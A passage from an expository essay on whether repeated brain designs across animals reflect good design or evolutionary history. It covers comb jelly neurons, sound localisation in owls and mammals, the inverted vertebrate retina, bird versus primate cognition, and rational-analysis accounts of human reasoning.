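Critics reply that the shared genes may only mark a position in the embryo's head, where different structures later evolved in different lineages. Another difficulty is that many animals on the branches between insects and vertebrates have neither a mushroom body nor an obvious pallium, so a shared origin requires several lineages to have lost or greatly reduced theirs. Lancelets, which are small, fish-like relatives of vertebrates, may have something like a pallium, though. In 2021 Èlia Benito-Gutiérrez and colleagues described a region at the front of the adult lancelet's brain with gene activity similar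 to that of the vertebrate forebrain.

Cells can also come to use the same genes because they do similar work, as happens in the chicken's pallium. The evidence seems to suggest that the ancestor had some nerve cells for handling smells in this part of the head, but it gives little reason to think the ancestor had the fan-out, fan-in circuit. Even a shared origin with the pallium wouldn't explain the match with the cerebellum, which grows from a different part of the brain.

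### Did neurons evolve twice?

If neurons themselves evolved separately in comb jellies, these animals would be the most independent test of all. Roughly 600 million years ago, they split from the other groups that have neurons. They have no brain, but a net of neurons under the skin helps coordinate their behaviour. A gravity-sensing organ adjusts the beating of the hair-like combs they swim with.

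The case for a separate origin depends partly on whether comb jellies or sponges branched off first, which is unsettled. Sponges lack nerve cells, as do placozoans, tiny flat animals that branched off after both groups in many family trees. If comb jellies went first, two separate origins require two changes, while a single origin requires three, because sponges and placozoans must each have lost their neurons. If sponges went first, both histories require two changes, because with a single origin only placozoans must have lost their neurons. But these counts give gains and losses equal weight, and evolving a nervous system is probably much harder than losing one. Even proof that comb jellies branched off first therefore wouldn't settle the question.

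The other evidence comes from the neurons themselves. In 2014 Leonid Moroz and colleagues reported that a comb jelly's genome lacked many of the genes that other animals use in their nervous systems, including those for making and detecting serotonin and dopamine. In 2023 Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues used electron microscopy to reconstruct part of a young comb jelly's nerve net. Neurons are usually separate cells, but these had fused, so signals could pass between them without crossing a synapse.

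Both findings have other possible explanations. In 2023, Matthew Goulty and colleagues concluded that the full system for signalling with serotonin and dopamine arose only in bilaterians. If so, jellyfish lack it too, and its absence in comb jellies is not evidence of a separate origin. Fused neurons also occur in some relatives of jellyfish and in the giant nerve fibres of squid. Comb jellies also have synapses between neurons and other kinds of cell.

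Some evidence also supports a single origin of neurons. In 2022, Eisuke Hayakawa and colleagues found that comb jellies and cnidarians both have neurons that signal with short chains of amino acids, and that these neurons use some of the same genes. But a common ancestor could have had cells that released such signals without being neurons, and placozoans have similar cells today.

Researchers have not settled how many times these signalling cells originated. A second origin would show that they can evolve repeatedly, but we would learn little from it about the architecture of capable minds, since comb jellies never evolved a complex brain.

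### Deep homology and degrees of independence

In each of these comparisons, the lineages used some parts they had inherited from a common ancestor. The biologist Neil Shubin and colleagues named this deep homology in 1997. In a well-known 1995 experiment, researchers in Walter Gehring's laboratory activated the mouse gene *Pax6*, which helps to start eye development, in parts of fly larvae that normally become legs and wings. Those parts grew fly eye tissue, even though the gene came from a mouse. Both lineages had inherited a way to start building an eye, but the eye's design evolved later in each.

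Whether two structures evolved independently therefore depends on which parts we compare. The three-role circuits of birds and mammals may have evolved independently, but their inhibitory neurons did not. Mushroom bodies and the cerebellum appear to have evolved independently, although synapses and much of the molecular machinery that both use to change them existed before their lineages split.

Genes inherited from a common ancestor can weaken the evidence from repetition. Suppose there is an even chance that an ancestor had a set of genes that made some circuit easy to evolve. Each descendant lineage has an 80% chance of evolving the circuit with those genes and a 10% chance without them. Before we look at any lineage, the chance that a given one has the circuit is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%. If we find the circuit in one lineage, the chance that the ancestor had the genes rises to 0.4/0.45,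 or about 89%, and the chance that a second lineage has the circuit rises to about 72%. A second case is therefore much less surprising than it would be if the lineages were unrelated, so it adds less to the case for good design.

The repetition is still some evidence of good design, because inherited genes don't explain why selection kept a circuit or why several lineages enlarged it. Fan-out, fan-in learning circuits are the strongest case for a recurring good design, because they occur in distant lineages and in structures as different as the mushroom body and the cerebellum. But they are only one component of a mind, and outside vertebrates there is much less evidence of a shared way of organising a whole brain.

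| Feature | Does it recur? | How independent are the cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading signals to many small cells, then collecting them in fewer | Yes, in mushroom bodies, the cerebellum and the vertical lobe | Probably high for the circuits, lower for the genes their cells use |
| Keeping most of those small cells quiet | Clearly in insects; disputed in the cerebellum and untested in the octopus | Uncertain |
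| Learning by changing the strength of connections | Yes, but at different stages of the circuit and in different directions | Much of the molecular machinery is inherited |
| Input, integration and output neurons in sensory circuits | Yes, in birds and mammals | Disputed, and inhibitory neurons are inherited |
| Layers throughout the main region for cognition | No, birds have them only in sensory areas | – |
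| The same kinds of excitatory neuron in the same roles | No, birds and mammals often use different kinds | – |
| Strong central control of the body | No, octopus arms control much of their own movement and comb jellies have no brain | – |
| Separate neurons that signal to one another across synapses | Usually, but part of the comb jelly's nerve net is fused | Unknown until biologists settle how often neurons evolved |

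## When brains differ, is one design better?

A difference between two brains is evidence of path dependence only if both lineages faced the same task under the same constraints. Otherwise, each may have the best design for its own conditions. For example, a heavy brain is a greater burden for a flying bird than for a monkey, so we don't need history to explain why birds have lighter brains.

It is also a mistake to assume that every brain is optimal. Cisek and Hayden (2022), in *Neuroscience needs evolution*, complain that neuroscientists often mention natural selection only to justify this assumption. But selection can only modify inherited designs, so researchers have to argue for optimality case by case. They also have to argue for the influence of history case by case.

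### Separating history from good design

One way to tell the two apart is to:

1. Define the task and list the costs and limits, such as energy, space and noise.
2. Calculate the best design for each animal, given its own body and surroundings.
3. Compare each animal's actual design with its own optimum, and see whether history explains whatever doesn't fit.

Suppose one visual system is 80% accurate and uses 10 units of food a day, and another is 90% accurate and uses 17. If each percentage point of accuracy brings a hunter one unit of food a day, the less accurate system leaves it with 70 units and the more accurate one with 73. If each point brings a grazer only half a unit, the less accurate system leaves it with 30 and the more accurate one with 28. A hunter with the more accurate system and a grazer with the less accurate one would each have the better design for that animal. A hunter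 with the less accurate system would need another explanation, such as a local peak that its lineage never left. If both systems had worked equally well for both animals, history or chance would probably explain which one each lineage got.

The weak point of this test is the list of each design's drawbacks. Someone who thinks brain designs are optimal can explain away almost any mismatch by adding a drawback, and someone who favors historical explanations can nearly always find a cause in the animal's ancestry. Either explanation is more convincing if it correctly predicts something nobody has checked yet.

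### How owls and gerbils locate sounds

A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. This delay is at most about 690 microseconds (millionths of a second) in humans and about 120 in gerbils, which have much smaller heads. Many animals use the delay to locate sounds, but their brains seem to represent it in different ways.

Barn owls locate sounds with a kind of neural map that the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed in 1948. Signals from the two ears travel along nerve fibres to a row of neurons, and each neuron responds most when both signals arrive together. The fibres delay the signals by different amounts for different neurons. If a sound reaches the left ear 50 microseconds before the right, the most active neuron is the one whose left-ear signal takes 50 microseconds longer to arrive than its right-ear signal. The position of the most active neuron therefore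 indicates the direction of the sound.

Small mammals appear to compare activity in two broad channels. Most neurons in each channel respond best to a time difference between the ears that is larger than the animal's head can produce. A neuron's response hardly changes near its peak, so it provides more information about small time differences if they fall on the steep part of its response curve.

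For example, suppose a neuron's response to a steady tone follows a cosine curve between 0 and 1. A 500-hertz tone repeats every 2,000 microseconds, so a gerbil's range of time differences between its ears, from 120 microseconds early to 120 late, is only 12% of a cycle. A neuron that responds best to a difference of zero drops from 1 to about 0.96 at either end of the range. A neuron that responds best to a difference of 500 microseconds, a quarter of a cycle, goes from 0.32 at one end to 0.68 at the other.

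The range covers more of the cycle when the head is larger or the tone is higher-pitched. For a human listening to a 1,000-hertz tone, it covers more than a whole cycle. Every neuron's curve then has a flat part somewhere in the range, so a brain needs neurons with many different preferences to be accurate in every direction.

Harper and McAlpine (2004), in *Optimal neural population coding of an auditory spatial cue*, calculated which preferences neurons should have to represent natural time differences between the ears most accurately. For small heads and low frequencies, the best code was two groups of neurons with preferences outside the natural range, as found in small mammals. For large heads and high frequencies, it was an even spread of preferences within the range, as found in barn owls, which can use time differences in sounds of several thousand hertz. For humans, the best code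 changed from two groups to an even spread at 400 hertz.

If this is right, we don't need separate ancestry to explain why owls and gerbils differ. The model also implies that one species should use different codes for low and high sounds. Harper, Scott and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency*, tested this with recordings from five mammals. Below a certain frequency, which depends on head size, most neurons should prefer time differences beyond the natural range:

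| Animal | Largest natural difference (microseconds) | Model predicts two channels below | Neurons below that frequency that prefer a difference beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo rat | 105 | 1,143 Hz | 48 of 56 (86%) |
| Gerbil | 120 | 1,000 Hz | 28 of 34 (82%) |
| Cat | 250–325 | 387 Hz | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| Guinea pig | 245–330 | 369 Hz | 69 of 94 (73%) |
| Rhesus macaque | 470–575 | 209 Hz | 51 of 78 (65%) |

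At somewhat higher frequencies, the cats, guinea pigs and macaques had a cluster of neurons that preferred a difference near zero. At still higher frequencies, they had two clusters within the natural range. The model had predicted both patterns, unlike the map or the two-channel account. Above about 1,000 hertz, the macaques' preferences were statistically indistinguishable from an even spread, as the model had also predicted. This is good evidence for optimality, because the theory came before the analysis.

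The model doesn't fit perfectly, because cats and guinea pigs have similar ranges but cats change from one pattern to the next at higher frequencies. Harper and colleagues suggest that cats, as predators, concentrate on sounds from straight ahead. That may be true, but almost any model could be made to fit the data by adding an assumption like this.

Other researchers have questioned how much the calculation shows. According to *Resolution of interaural time differences in the avian sound localization circuit*, the best possible code at a given frequency may still be too inaccurate for an animal to use, and Harper and McAlpine's measure wouldn't reveal this. The model also assumes pure tones, while most natural sounds are mixtures of frequencies. In *Frequency-Invariant Representation of Interaural Time Differences in Mammals*, Lüling, Siveke and colleagues (2011) point out that a change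 in frequency affects some neurons very differently from others, which makes it unclear how a brain separates time differences from pitch.

Chickens may have a brain feature that history explains better than good design does. In 2008, Christine Köppl and Catherine Carr reported that the chicken's brainstem contains a map of differences in when sound reaches the two ears, although chickens have small heads and hear best at much lower frequencies than barn owls do. Chickens may have this map because their ancestors had one. But an air passage through the skull connects a bird's ears and may enlarge the time differences, so the best way for a chicken to encode them is uncertain.

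A limit on human hearing may be a leftover too. We can't use the difference in a pure tone's arrival time at our two ears above about 1,500 hertz. One explanation is that this protects us from mistakes, because the brain can't tell which ear is ahead once the difference exceeds half a cycle. But the difference can reach 690 microseconds, so mistakes should begin at about 725 hertz. Hartmann and Macaulay (2014), in *Anatomical limits on interaural time differences*, found that the explanation works only if the brainstem evolved or developed to suit heads half the size of an adult's. With heads that size, mistakes would begin at about 1,450 hertz. The limit might therefore be a relic of smaller-headed ancestors, or it might just reflect the size of our heads in infancy.

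### The backwards retina

Biologists have no comparable calculation for the retina, and they disagree about its disadvantages. In vertebrates, the light-sensitive cells face away from the light, which has to pass through several layers of neurons to reach them. The nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap, which creates a blind spot. In octopuses, the light-sensitive cells face the light and the fibres leave from the back.

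Cisek and Hayden think the vertebrate layout has no adaptive value. On their account, the light-sensitive cells of distant ancestors pointed outwards from a flat sheet of nervous tissue. When embryos began to fold this sheet into a tube, the cells ended up pointing inwards. This did no harm to small, transparent animals that used light mainly to keep track of day and night. Eyes later grew out from the sides of the tube with the cells still facing the wrong way, and turning them round would have disrupted the rest of the eye's development. Octopus embryos don't form a tube like this.

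All living vertebrates, from lampreys to eagles, have the same basic retina, with five classes of neuron whose cell bodies form three layers, according to *The vertebrate retina*. We would expect this if the layout became entrenched early. It also means that vertebrates count as a single case, however many species have the layout. *A median eye origin of the vertebrate retina explains its unique circuitry* traces the retina to a burrowing ancestor that probably lost the eyes on the sides of its head and kept one in the middle. If so, vertebrate eyes depend on a rather unlikely sequence of events. But *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling* (Oomens, 2024) explores the possibility that the way eyes formed made the retina's inversion unavoidable.

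The reflective layer that makes many animals' eyes shine at night is also cited as evidence that the layout is a flaw, but this evidence is weak. The layer sends light back through the retina, giving the light-sensitive cells a second chance to catch it. The Human Evolution Blog's *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (2023) reports that such layers evolved dozens of times in vertebrates, and argues that they compensate for the retina's orientation. But such a layer would help an animal see in the dark even if no neurons were in the way.

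Baden and Nilsson (2022), in *Is our retina really upside down?*, argue that the inverted retina has many benefits, which evolution might never have exploited if eyes had started off the other way round. One likely benefit is that it saves space. An eye needs some distance between the lens and the light-sensitive cells to form an image, and an inverted retina puts its neurons in that gap. Putting a layer of neurons 0.2 millimetres thick behind the light-sensitive cells instead would add 20% to the depth of an eye that needs a gap of 1 millimetre, but only 1% if the gap is 20 millimetres. The saving therefore matters most to small animals, such as early vertebrates.

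Comparing the two retinas alone is also misleading, because they do different amounts of visual processing. An octopus's retina contains mainly light-sensitive cells, and the processing happens in the optic lobes, as *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* explains. A fair comparison would include the optic lobes and measure the energy and space each whole visual system uses.

Some features of the vertebrate retina may compensate for an inherited problem: light must pass through layers of neurons before it reaches the photoreceptors. Funnel-shaped support cells carry light through these layers, much as optical fibres do. SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina* describes a three-dimensional model of how well an array of these cells preserves detail. The cells reduce the problem, but an octopus doesn't have it because its photoreceptors are in front of its neurons.

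Blood vessels within the retina cause another problem by scattering light, but birds have none there. The Transmitter's *Inner retina of birds powers sight sans oxygen* (2026) reports that the inner retina works without oxygen, apparently using glucose from the pecten, a structure full of blood vessels that is unique to birds' eyes. This process is about 15 times less efficient than using oxygen to release energy, but it lets birds have a thicker retina with more cells and sharper sight.

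History is probably the main reason our retinas face the way they do. It is much less clear that vertebrates are worse off as a result, since eagles have some of the sharpest eyes of any animal. The retina is therefore better evidence that two layouts are viable than that history left us with a bad one.

### Two circuits for one way of swimming

Researchers can identify individual neurons in sea slugs and even change the connections between them. The species *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris* both swim by bending their bodies from side to side. Every family in their group includes species that swim this way, so the two probably inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor.

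Sakurai and Katz (2017), in *Artificial Synaptic Rewiring Demonstrates that Distinct Neural Circuit Configurations Underlie Homologous Behaviors*, found that *Melibe* and *Dendronotus* produce the same swimming movement with different circuits. Both have a pair of neurons called Si3. In *Melibe*, other neurons generate the swimming rhythm and Si3 adjusts its timing. In *Dendronotus*, Si3 is part of the circuit that generates the rhythm. When Sakurai and Katz blocked Si3's synapses with the drug curare, the rhythm slowed in *Melibe* but stopped in *Dendronotus*.

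Sakurai and Katz then replaced the blocked synapses with artificial ones. A computer measured the voltage in one neuron, calculated the current that a synapse would produce, and injected it into the next neuron. This restored the normal rhythm in both species. They also used the method to connect the *Dendronotus* neurons in the *Melibe* pattern, and the rhythm returned even though the drug still blocked the natural synapses. The difference in wiring was therefore enough to explain why the drug affected the two species differently.

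The two species swim the same way but use different circuits. If their ancestors never stopped swimming this way, at least one lineage switched circuits without losing the ability. Small circuits may therefore be easier for evolution to change than the layout of a retina. This is also a reason not to infer a shared circuit from shared behaviour, even in close relatives.

The two circuits may not be equally good. They fail in different ways, and *Melibe*'s would be safer if anything in nature interfered with Si3's synapses as curare does. The experiment didn't compare the circuits' other drawbacks, so each might still be the better one for its own species.

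Another style of swimming, bending up and down, probably evolved several times in a wider group of sea slugs. *Neurochemical and Neuroanatomical Identification of Central Pattern Generator Neuron Homologues* concludes that the circuits for it must have arisen from neurons that had other functions in the ancestor. Even species that can't swim this way have one of these neurons. Repeated evolution started from shared parts here, as it did in the brains of birds and mammals.

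### Birds and primates

Nobody can calculate the best design for a whole brain, so researchers have compared how well different brains perform. Birds lack the large brain and the cortex that, according to Güntürkün's *Why birds are smart* (2024), are commonly believed necessary for complex cognition. But in 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported that parrots and songbirds have, on average, about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass.

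Some of these birds do very well on tests of reasoning. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, tested six kea, a parrot from New Zealand. The birds saw two jars that contained black tokens, which earned a reward, and orange tokens, which didn't. An experimenter took a token from each jar, keeping it hidden in a closed hand, and the bird chose a hand. The best strategy was to choose the hand that had taken a token from the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens.

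In one test of six kea, both jars had 20 black tokens, but one had 100 orange tokens and the other had 4. In another, both had 63 orange tokens, but one had 57 black tokens and the other had 3. Four of the six chose the better jar, the one with the higher proportion of black tokens, at least 15 times in their first 20 trials of both tests. A guessing bird would do this in a single test about 2% of the time. Chimpanzees also seem to use proportions, while capuchin monkeys fail tests like the second one because they just avoid orange tokens.

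Bastos and Taylor then put a barrier halfway down each jar, so the experimenter could reach only the tokens above it. Five of the six kea took the barrier into account in both versions of this test. In a final experiment, three of the six preferred an experimenter who had earlier picked black tokens from a mostly orange jar, even though both experimenters now used jars with equal numbers of each colour.

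Bastos and Taylor conclude that kea use relative frequencies and can combine them with physical and social information. Proportions may not fully explain the results, though, because a bird that subtracted the number of orange tokens from the number of black would also have chosen correctly in every test of the first two experiments. A choice between a jar with 20 black and 10 orange tokens and one with 4 black and 1 orange would distinguish the two rules, since a bird using subtraction would choose the first jar and a bird using proportions would choose the second. Whichever rule kea use, they can match apes on this kind of task without a mammalian cortex.

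To find out whether one architecture gets more out of each neuron, Tegan McCaslin compared two parrots and two monkeys in AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019). She chose them in pairs with similar numbers of neurons:

| Animal | Neurons (billions) | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons per gram (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey parrot | 1.6 | 8.8 | 182 |
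| Owl monkey | 1.5 | 15.7 | 96 |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 | 20.7 | 150 |
| Squirrel monkey | 3.2 | 30.2 | 106 |

McCaslin collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild, and wrote summaries that hid, wherever possible, which animals were birds. Eighty-three people rated how cognitively complex the behaviour seemed, including a panel of six, McCaslin among them, who rated a longer pilot version.

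In the main survey, the raters considered tool use the best evidence of intelligence. They scored macaws and squirrel monkeys about equally on it, and scored both more than 3.5 points above the animals with half as many neurons. No gap in any other category exceeded 1.5 points. Monkeys did better on navigation and choice of shelter, while parrots did slightly better on social behaviour. Overall, the number of neurons made more difference to the ratings than whether the animal was a bird or a primate.

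Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* takes this to suggest that the different organisation of bird and mammal brains doesn't matter much. The survey is too weak to show that. The raters weren't experts in animal behaviour, and nobody has checked the method against other measures of animal intelligence. With only two species of each kind, one unusual species could skew the result. The result also depends heavily on tool use, and McCaslin scored the two smaller-brained animals as non-users because she found no reports of them using tools in the wild. Grey parrots do use tools in captivity, and may do so unnoticed in the wild.

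Animals matched by neuron count can also differ in brain weight and energy use. The macaw's brain is about a third lighter than the squirrel monkey's. In 2022 Kaya von Eugen and colleagues reported that pigeon neurons use about a third as much glucose as the average mammalian neuron. If that is also true of parrots, equal performance per neuron would mean that birds get much more performance from each unit of energy than mammals do.

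Counting only the neurons in the pallium could favour the monkeys instead. Parrots have most of their neurons there, while monkeys have most of theirs in the cerebellum. If a parrot and a monkey with the same total number of neurons perform equally well, the monkey does as much with fewer pallial neurons, unless its cerebellum contributes a lot to cognition. So which architecture looks better depends on whether we compare brains by weight, energy use or number of neurons, and on which neurons we count.

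Even if these animals performed equally well, that would tell us little about larger brains. The macaw has about as many neurons as a squirrel monkey, but a human has about 86 billion, far more than any living bird. The need to fly may have kept birds' brains small, or their way of life may never have favored larger ones. A clustered pallium may also work less well at that size, and comparing living birds with small monkeys can't rule that out.

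## Is human reasoning a collection of leftovers or a near-optimal design?

Psychologists have tried to calculate the best design for human abilities such as remembering, estimating and deciding. People make systematic errors in all three. These errors may be left over from older systems that evolution modified but couldn't replace, or may come from good methods that give up some accuracy to save time.

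### The mind as a kluge

A kluge, in engineers' slang, is a clumsy solution that works well enough. Gary Marcus, in *Kluge* (2008), applies the word to human memory, belief, choice and the pursuit of happiness. He asks, for example, why eyewitnesses are so unreliable and why people throw good money after bad. His explanation resembles Jacob's account of tinkering. A review in Inlander quotes his view that a reflexive system evolved before deliberate reasoning and that the two can conflict.

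Marcus's main example is memory. A computer stores each item at an address and can go straight to it. People retrieve memories through cues, such as what they are seeing or thinking about. Cues are useful in an emergency, because someone who sees claws and hears a growl has to remember the danger at once. They work badly when the present situation resembles many past ones. Scientific American's *Present imperfect* reports Marcus's example of people who forget where they parked in a garage they use often, because today's visit shares nearly all its cues with earlier visits. A computer would overwrite yesterday's parking space with today's. Marcus blames "evolutionary inertia" and thinks the same kind of memory also makes language harder to understand.

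Addresses have a drawback too, because a computer can go straight to an item only if it already has the address, and someone who hears a growl doesn't know which memory to look up. Search engines get around this by storing each page at an address and keeping an index that finds it from a few words. So a better design than ours seems possible, at least on a computer, but neurons might not be able to run it as efficiently.

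*Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* criticizes Marcus for comparing the mind with a perfect one without considering whether its limits might be useful. It cites a neural network that Jeffrey Elman trained on sentences, which learned more when its memory was limited to a few words at first and expanded later. But in 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found that similar networks could learn just as well with a full memory from the start, which weakens this evidence.

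### Errors that save time

The psychologist John Anderson set out the opposing programme, *rational analysis*, in a 1990 book. In this approach, researchers work out the best behaviour for a given goal and environment, assuming as little as possible about the mind's computational limits. If people behave differently, they revise the model.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, take the limits more seriously. Of all the procedures *h* that a brain can carry out, they look for the one that maximises

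E[*u*(result)] − E[cost]

where E means the expected value, *u* is how useful the result is, and the cost covers the time and mental resources that *h* uses up. People don't have to do this calculation in their heads. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, development and learning have already found procedures that score well on it.

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to the figure they started from. Suppose someone's first guess is 40 too low, each adjustment halves the remaining error, and the person loses one point for each unit of error.

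| Adjustments | Remaining error | Total cost if each adjustment costs 3 | Total cost if each adjustment costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| 3 | 5 | 14 | 23 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 26.5 |

The best plan is to stop after three adjustments, or after two if time is worth twice as much. Either way the final answer is too low, and it is further off when time is more valuable. Real adjustments are less regular. In Lieder and Griffiths's model, adjustments are random and only some are kept, but the stopping rule follows the same logic. They report that the model fits many anchoring effects.

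This approach also suggests another explanation for Marcus's two conflicting systems. Lieder and Griffiths cite calculations by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which combining a fast, error-prone system with a slow, accurate one can be the best use of limited resources. If that is right, having two systems isn't in itself a sign of a kluge, although our particular reflexes may still be very old.

### Forgetting what is unlikely to be needed

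Both sides use memory as evidence. Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), start from the fact that searching through memories takes effort. Let *C* be the effort of considering a memory, *G* the gain from retrieving the right one, and *p* the probability that this memory is the one needed. The search should stop when *C* > *pG*. A good memory system would therefore make the memories most likely to be needed the easiest to retrieve.

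To find out how *p* changes over time, Anderson and Schooler needed a record of the demands that the world makes on memory. They used 730 days of *New York Times* headlines from 1986 and 1987, because a reader who sees a name like Qaddafi has to remember who that is. They then worked out how a word's chance of appearing on a given day depended on how long ago it had last appeared. Using natural logarithms, the result was very close to

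log odds = −1.95 − 0.73 × log(days)

where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). A word that had last appeared one day earlier had about a 12% chance of appearing. After 10 days the chance was 2.6%, and after 100 days it was 0.5%. If retrieving the right memory is worth 50 times the cost of considering one, only memories with at least a 2% chance of being needed are worth considering. On these figures, a word falls below that level after about two weeks.

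Forgetting follows a curve of the same general shape. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when relearning them later. The curve that Anderson and Schooler fitted to his results gives a saving of 48% after an hour, 32% after a day and 21% after 31 days. Savings and the odds that a word will reappear each fall by a constant proportion with every tenfold increase in the delay, whereas radioactive material loses a constant proportion every hour.

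The shape alone is only modest evidence, because many unrelated things follow similar curves. The theory also allows the two curves to differ in steepness, which they do. A tenfold increase in the delay reduces the odds of a word reappearing by about 81% but savings by only 25%.

A more peculiar pattern is harder to explain as a coincidence. When people study something twice, they do better on a test soon afterwards if the two sessions were close together, but better on a much later test if the sessions were far apart. Anderson and Schooler found the same reversal in the headlines, among words that had appeared exactly twice in the previous 100 days. Two mentions close together, long ago, suggest a story that has ended, while widely spaced mentions suggest a subject that keeps coming back. They also found the reversal in what parents said to children and in who sent Anderson email.

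These results are good evidence that forgetting is adapted to how likely a memory is to be needed, but they don't explain why drivers forget where they parked. Drivers nearly always need that information, and only the latest space is useful, so a memory system that estimated need well would recall that space first.

### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

Critics suspect that this kind of analysis can hardly fail, because researchers choose both the task and the penalties in the model. Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued in 2011 that researchers had built many such models with too little attention to mental mechanisms and to measuring the real environment. In 2013 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that people had looked optimal partly because researchers picked favourable tasks and adjusted the details of each model to fit.

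Peter Wason's card puzzle illustrates the problem. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and are told that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true of the four cards. The right answer is the vowel and the odd number, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose the vowel and the even number, or the vowel alone. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reports that only 5 of 128 university students solved an equivalent puzzle about circles.

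In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that the usual choice is sensible if people treat the rule as a claim about the world at large. To find out whether a rare berry makes people ill, it is better to question those who have eaten it and those who are ill than the millions who are well. People may approach the puzzle this way, but the instructions asked only about the cards on the table, so the students look rational because they are being judged on a different task from the one they were set.

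Davis and Marcus raise a similar objection about the brain's limits in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article. They argue that if every feature of the brain counts as a limit, then whatever the brain does is the best it could do, and the theory explains nothing. If only limits on memory, information and computing power count, they think it explains little. It doesn't explain, for example, why parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, or why people recognise hundreds of old schoolmates but can't remember a ten-digit passport number. Ordinary people can remember far more if they learn the method of loci, which involves imagining each item at a point along a familiar route, so the usual limit can't come from their neurons.

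Lieder and Griffiths answer that a procedure can be the best one on average and still occasionally fail disastrously, which is a fair reply about the parachutists. They also suggest that memory is adapted to problems that mattered during evolution, such as social life and finding one's way, rather than to long numbers. This is less convincing, because nobody has measured the ancestral environment and researchers can easily describe it in whatever way fits the data. Finding a parked car also seems a lot like finding one's way.

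Their best reply is that researchers should measure limits separately, such as how fast nerves carry signals or how much a person can hold in mind. If they have to estimate a limit from behaviour, they should then test the model on other behaviour it wasn't built to explain. Lieder and Griffiths admit that these limits are still difficult to measure, but they can point to at least one successful prediction. A computer method searched for the best way to choose between gambles when it takes effort to look up each payoff. When the stakes were low and one outcome was very likely, it found a strategy that nobody had described before, in which a person looks only at what each gamble pays in the most likely case and takes the first that pays enough. A later experiment confirmed that people use this strategy in the kind of problem where it works best.

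The method can also show that people fall short of the optimum, at least when researchers decide in advance how much weight to give time and effort. In a study of planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time. In simple visual judgements, they tend to gather more information than they should.

Even a perfect score wouldn't refute Marcus, because the analysis takes the brain's limits as given. It counts a mental program as optimal if no other program would do better on the same hardware, so a program can be optimal even when the hardware is clumsy. Lieder and Griffiths treat whether evolution should have given us better brains as a separate question. In another commentary, Julia Haas and Colin Klein argue that the analysis should also allow for path dependence. For example, the brain may direct attention and effort by reusing a much older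 procedure for learning from rewards. Lieder and Griffiths welcome this as a useful addition.

The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett argues in *A Hierarchical Model of the Evolution of Human Brain Specializations* (2013) that adaptations in the brain usually combine inherited features with newer ones, just as a crab's claw is a modified version of a more general limb. Evidence that a mechanism is inherited therefore isn't evidence that it is badly adapted.

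### Does natural selection favour true beliefs?

Some philosophers have hoped to show from evolution alone that people must be rational. The argument, as Stich reconstructs it, is:

1. True beliefs generally help an animal more than false ones, so selection favours ways of reasoning that mostly produce true beliefs.
2. A way of reasoning that mostly produces true beliefs is rational.
3. Therefore selection favours rational ways of reasoning.

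Stich attacked this argument in the 1985 paper and again in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). His main case against the first premise comes from experiments by John Garcia. Rats that ate food with a distinctive taste and then became ill from radiation avoided that taste afterwards. Other laboratories got the same result when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. Stich suspects that most such illnesses in the wild come from infections unrelated to food. If so, a rat that behaves as though the food made it ill is usually wrong, but selection could still favour the habit.

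Suppose the food caused the illness only 20% of the time, and a rat loses 1 unit by avoiding a harmless food and 50 by eating a poisonous one again. Its average loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units if it avoids the food and 0.2 × 50 = 10 units if it eats the food again. The rat does much better by always avoiding the food, even though this is a mistake four times out of five.

Stich argues against the second premise with the example of toads, which learn to avoid a noxious millipede after one bad experience but keep swallowing metal pellets rolled past them until they are full. A toad's way of judging food works well on nearly everything it meets in nature, but it is hard to call that method rational when the toad applies it to pellets. Stich thinks people make similar mistakes when they apply old habits of thought to modern problems.

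The philosopher Richard Feldman objects that some of Stich's criticisms rest on doubtful interpretations of psychological experiments, but he also rejects the argument that evolution made us rational. Even if rational strategies would be an advantage, we might not have them, because the necessary variants might never have arisen or a lineage might be stuck on a local fitness peak.

The best answer to Stich replaces the guarantee with a weaker claim. Boudry and Vlerick (2014) defend it in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, a reply to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who argued that unguided evolution would give us no reason to trust our own minds. They accept that bacteria do well without any beliefs. But they argue that once a lineage uses beliefs to control its actions, those beliefs need to be roughly true in the situations that matter to it, just as birds need good wings although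 most animals need none. They quote Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett's view that survival's "exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances".

The rat helps show why this is plausible. A rat could behave just as cautiously if it correctly estimated a 20% chance that the food was poisonous and weighed the harm from each kind of mistake. If food then became so scarce that missing a harmless meal did 15 units of harm, avoiding the food would do 0.8 × 15 = 12 units of harm on average, compared with 10 for eating it. A rat with an accurate estimate could start eating, while one with a fixed false belief would go hungry. An animal gains more from getting a belief right when it bases more decisions on that belief.

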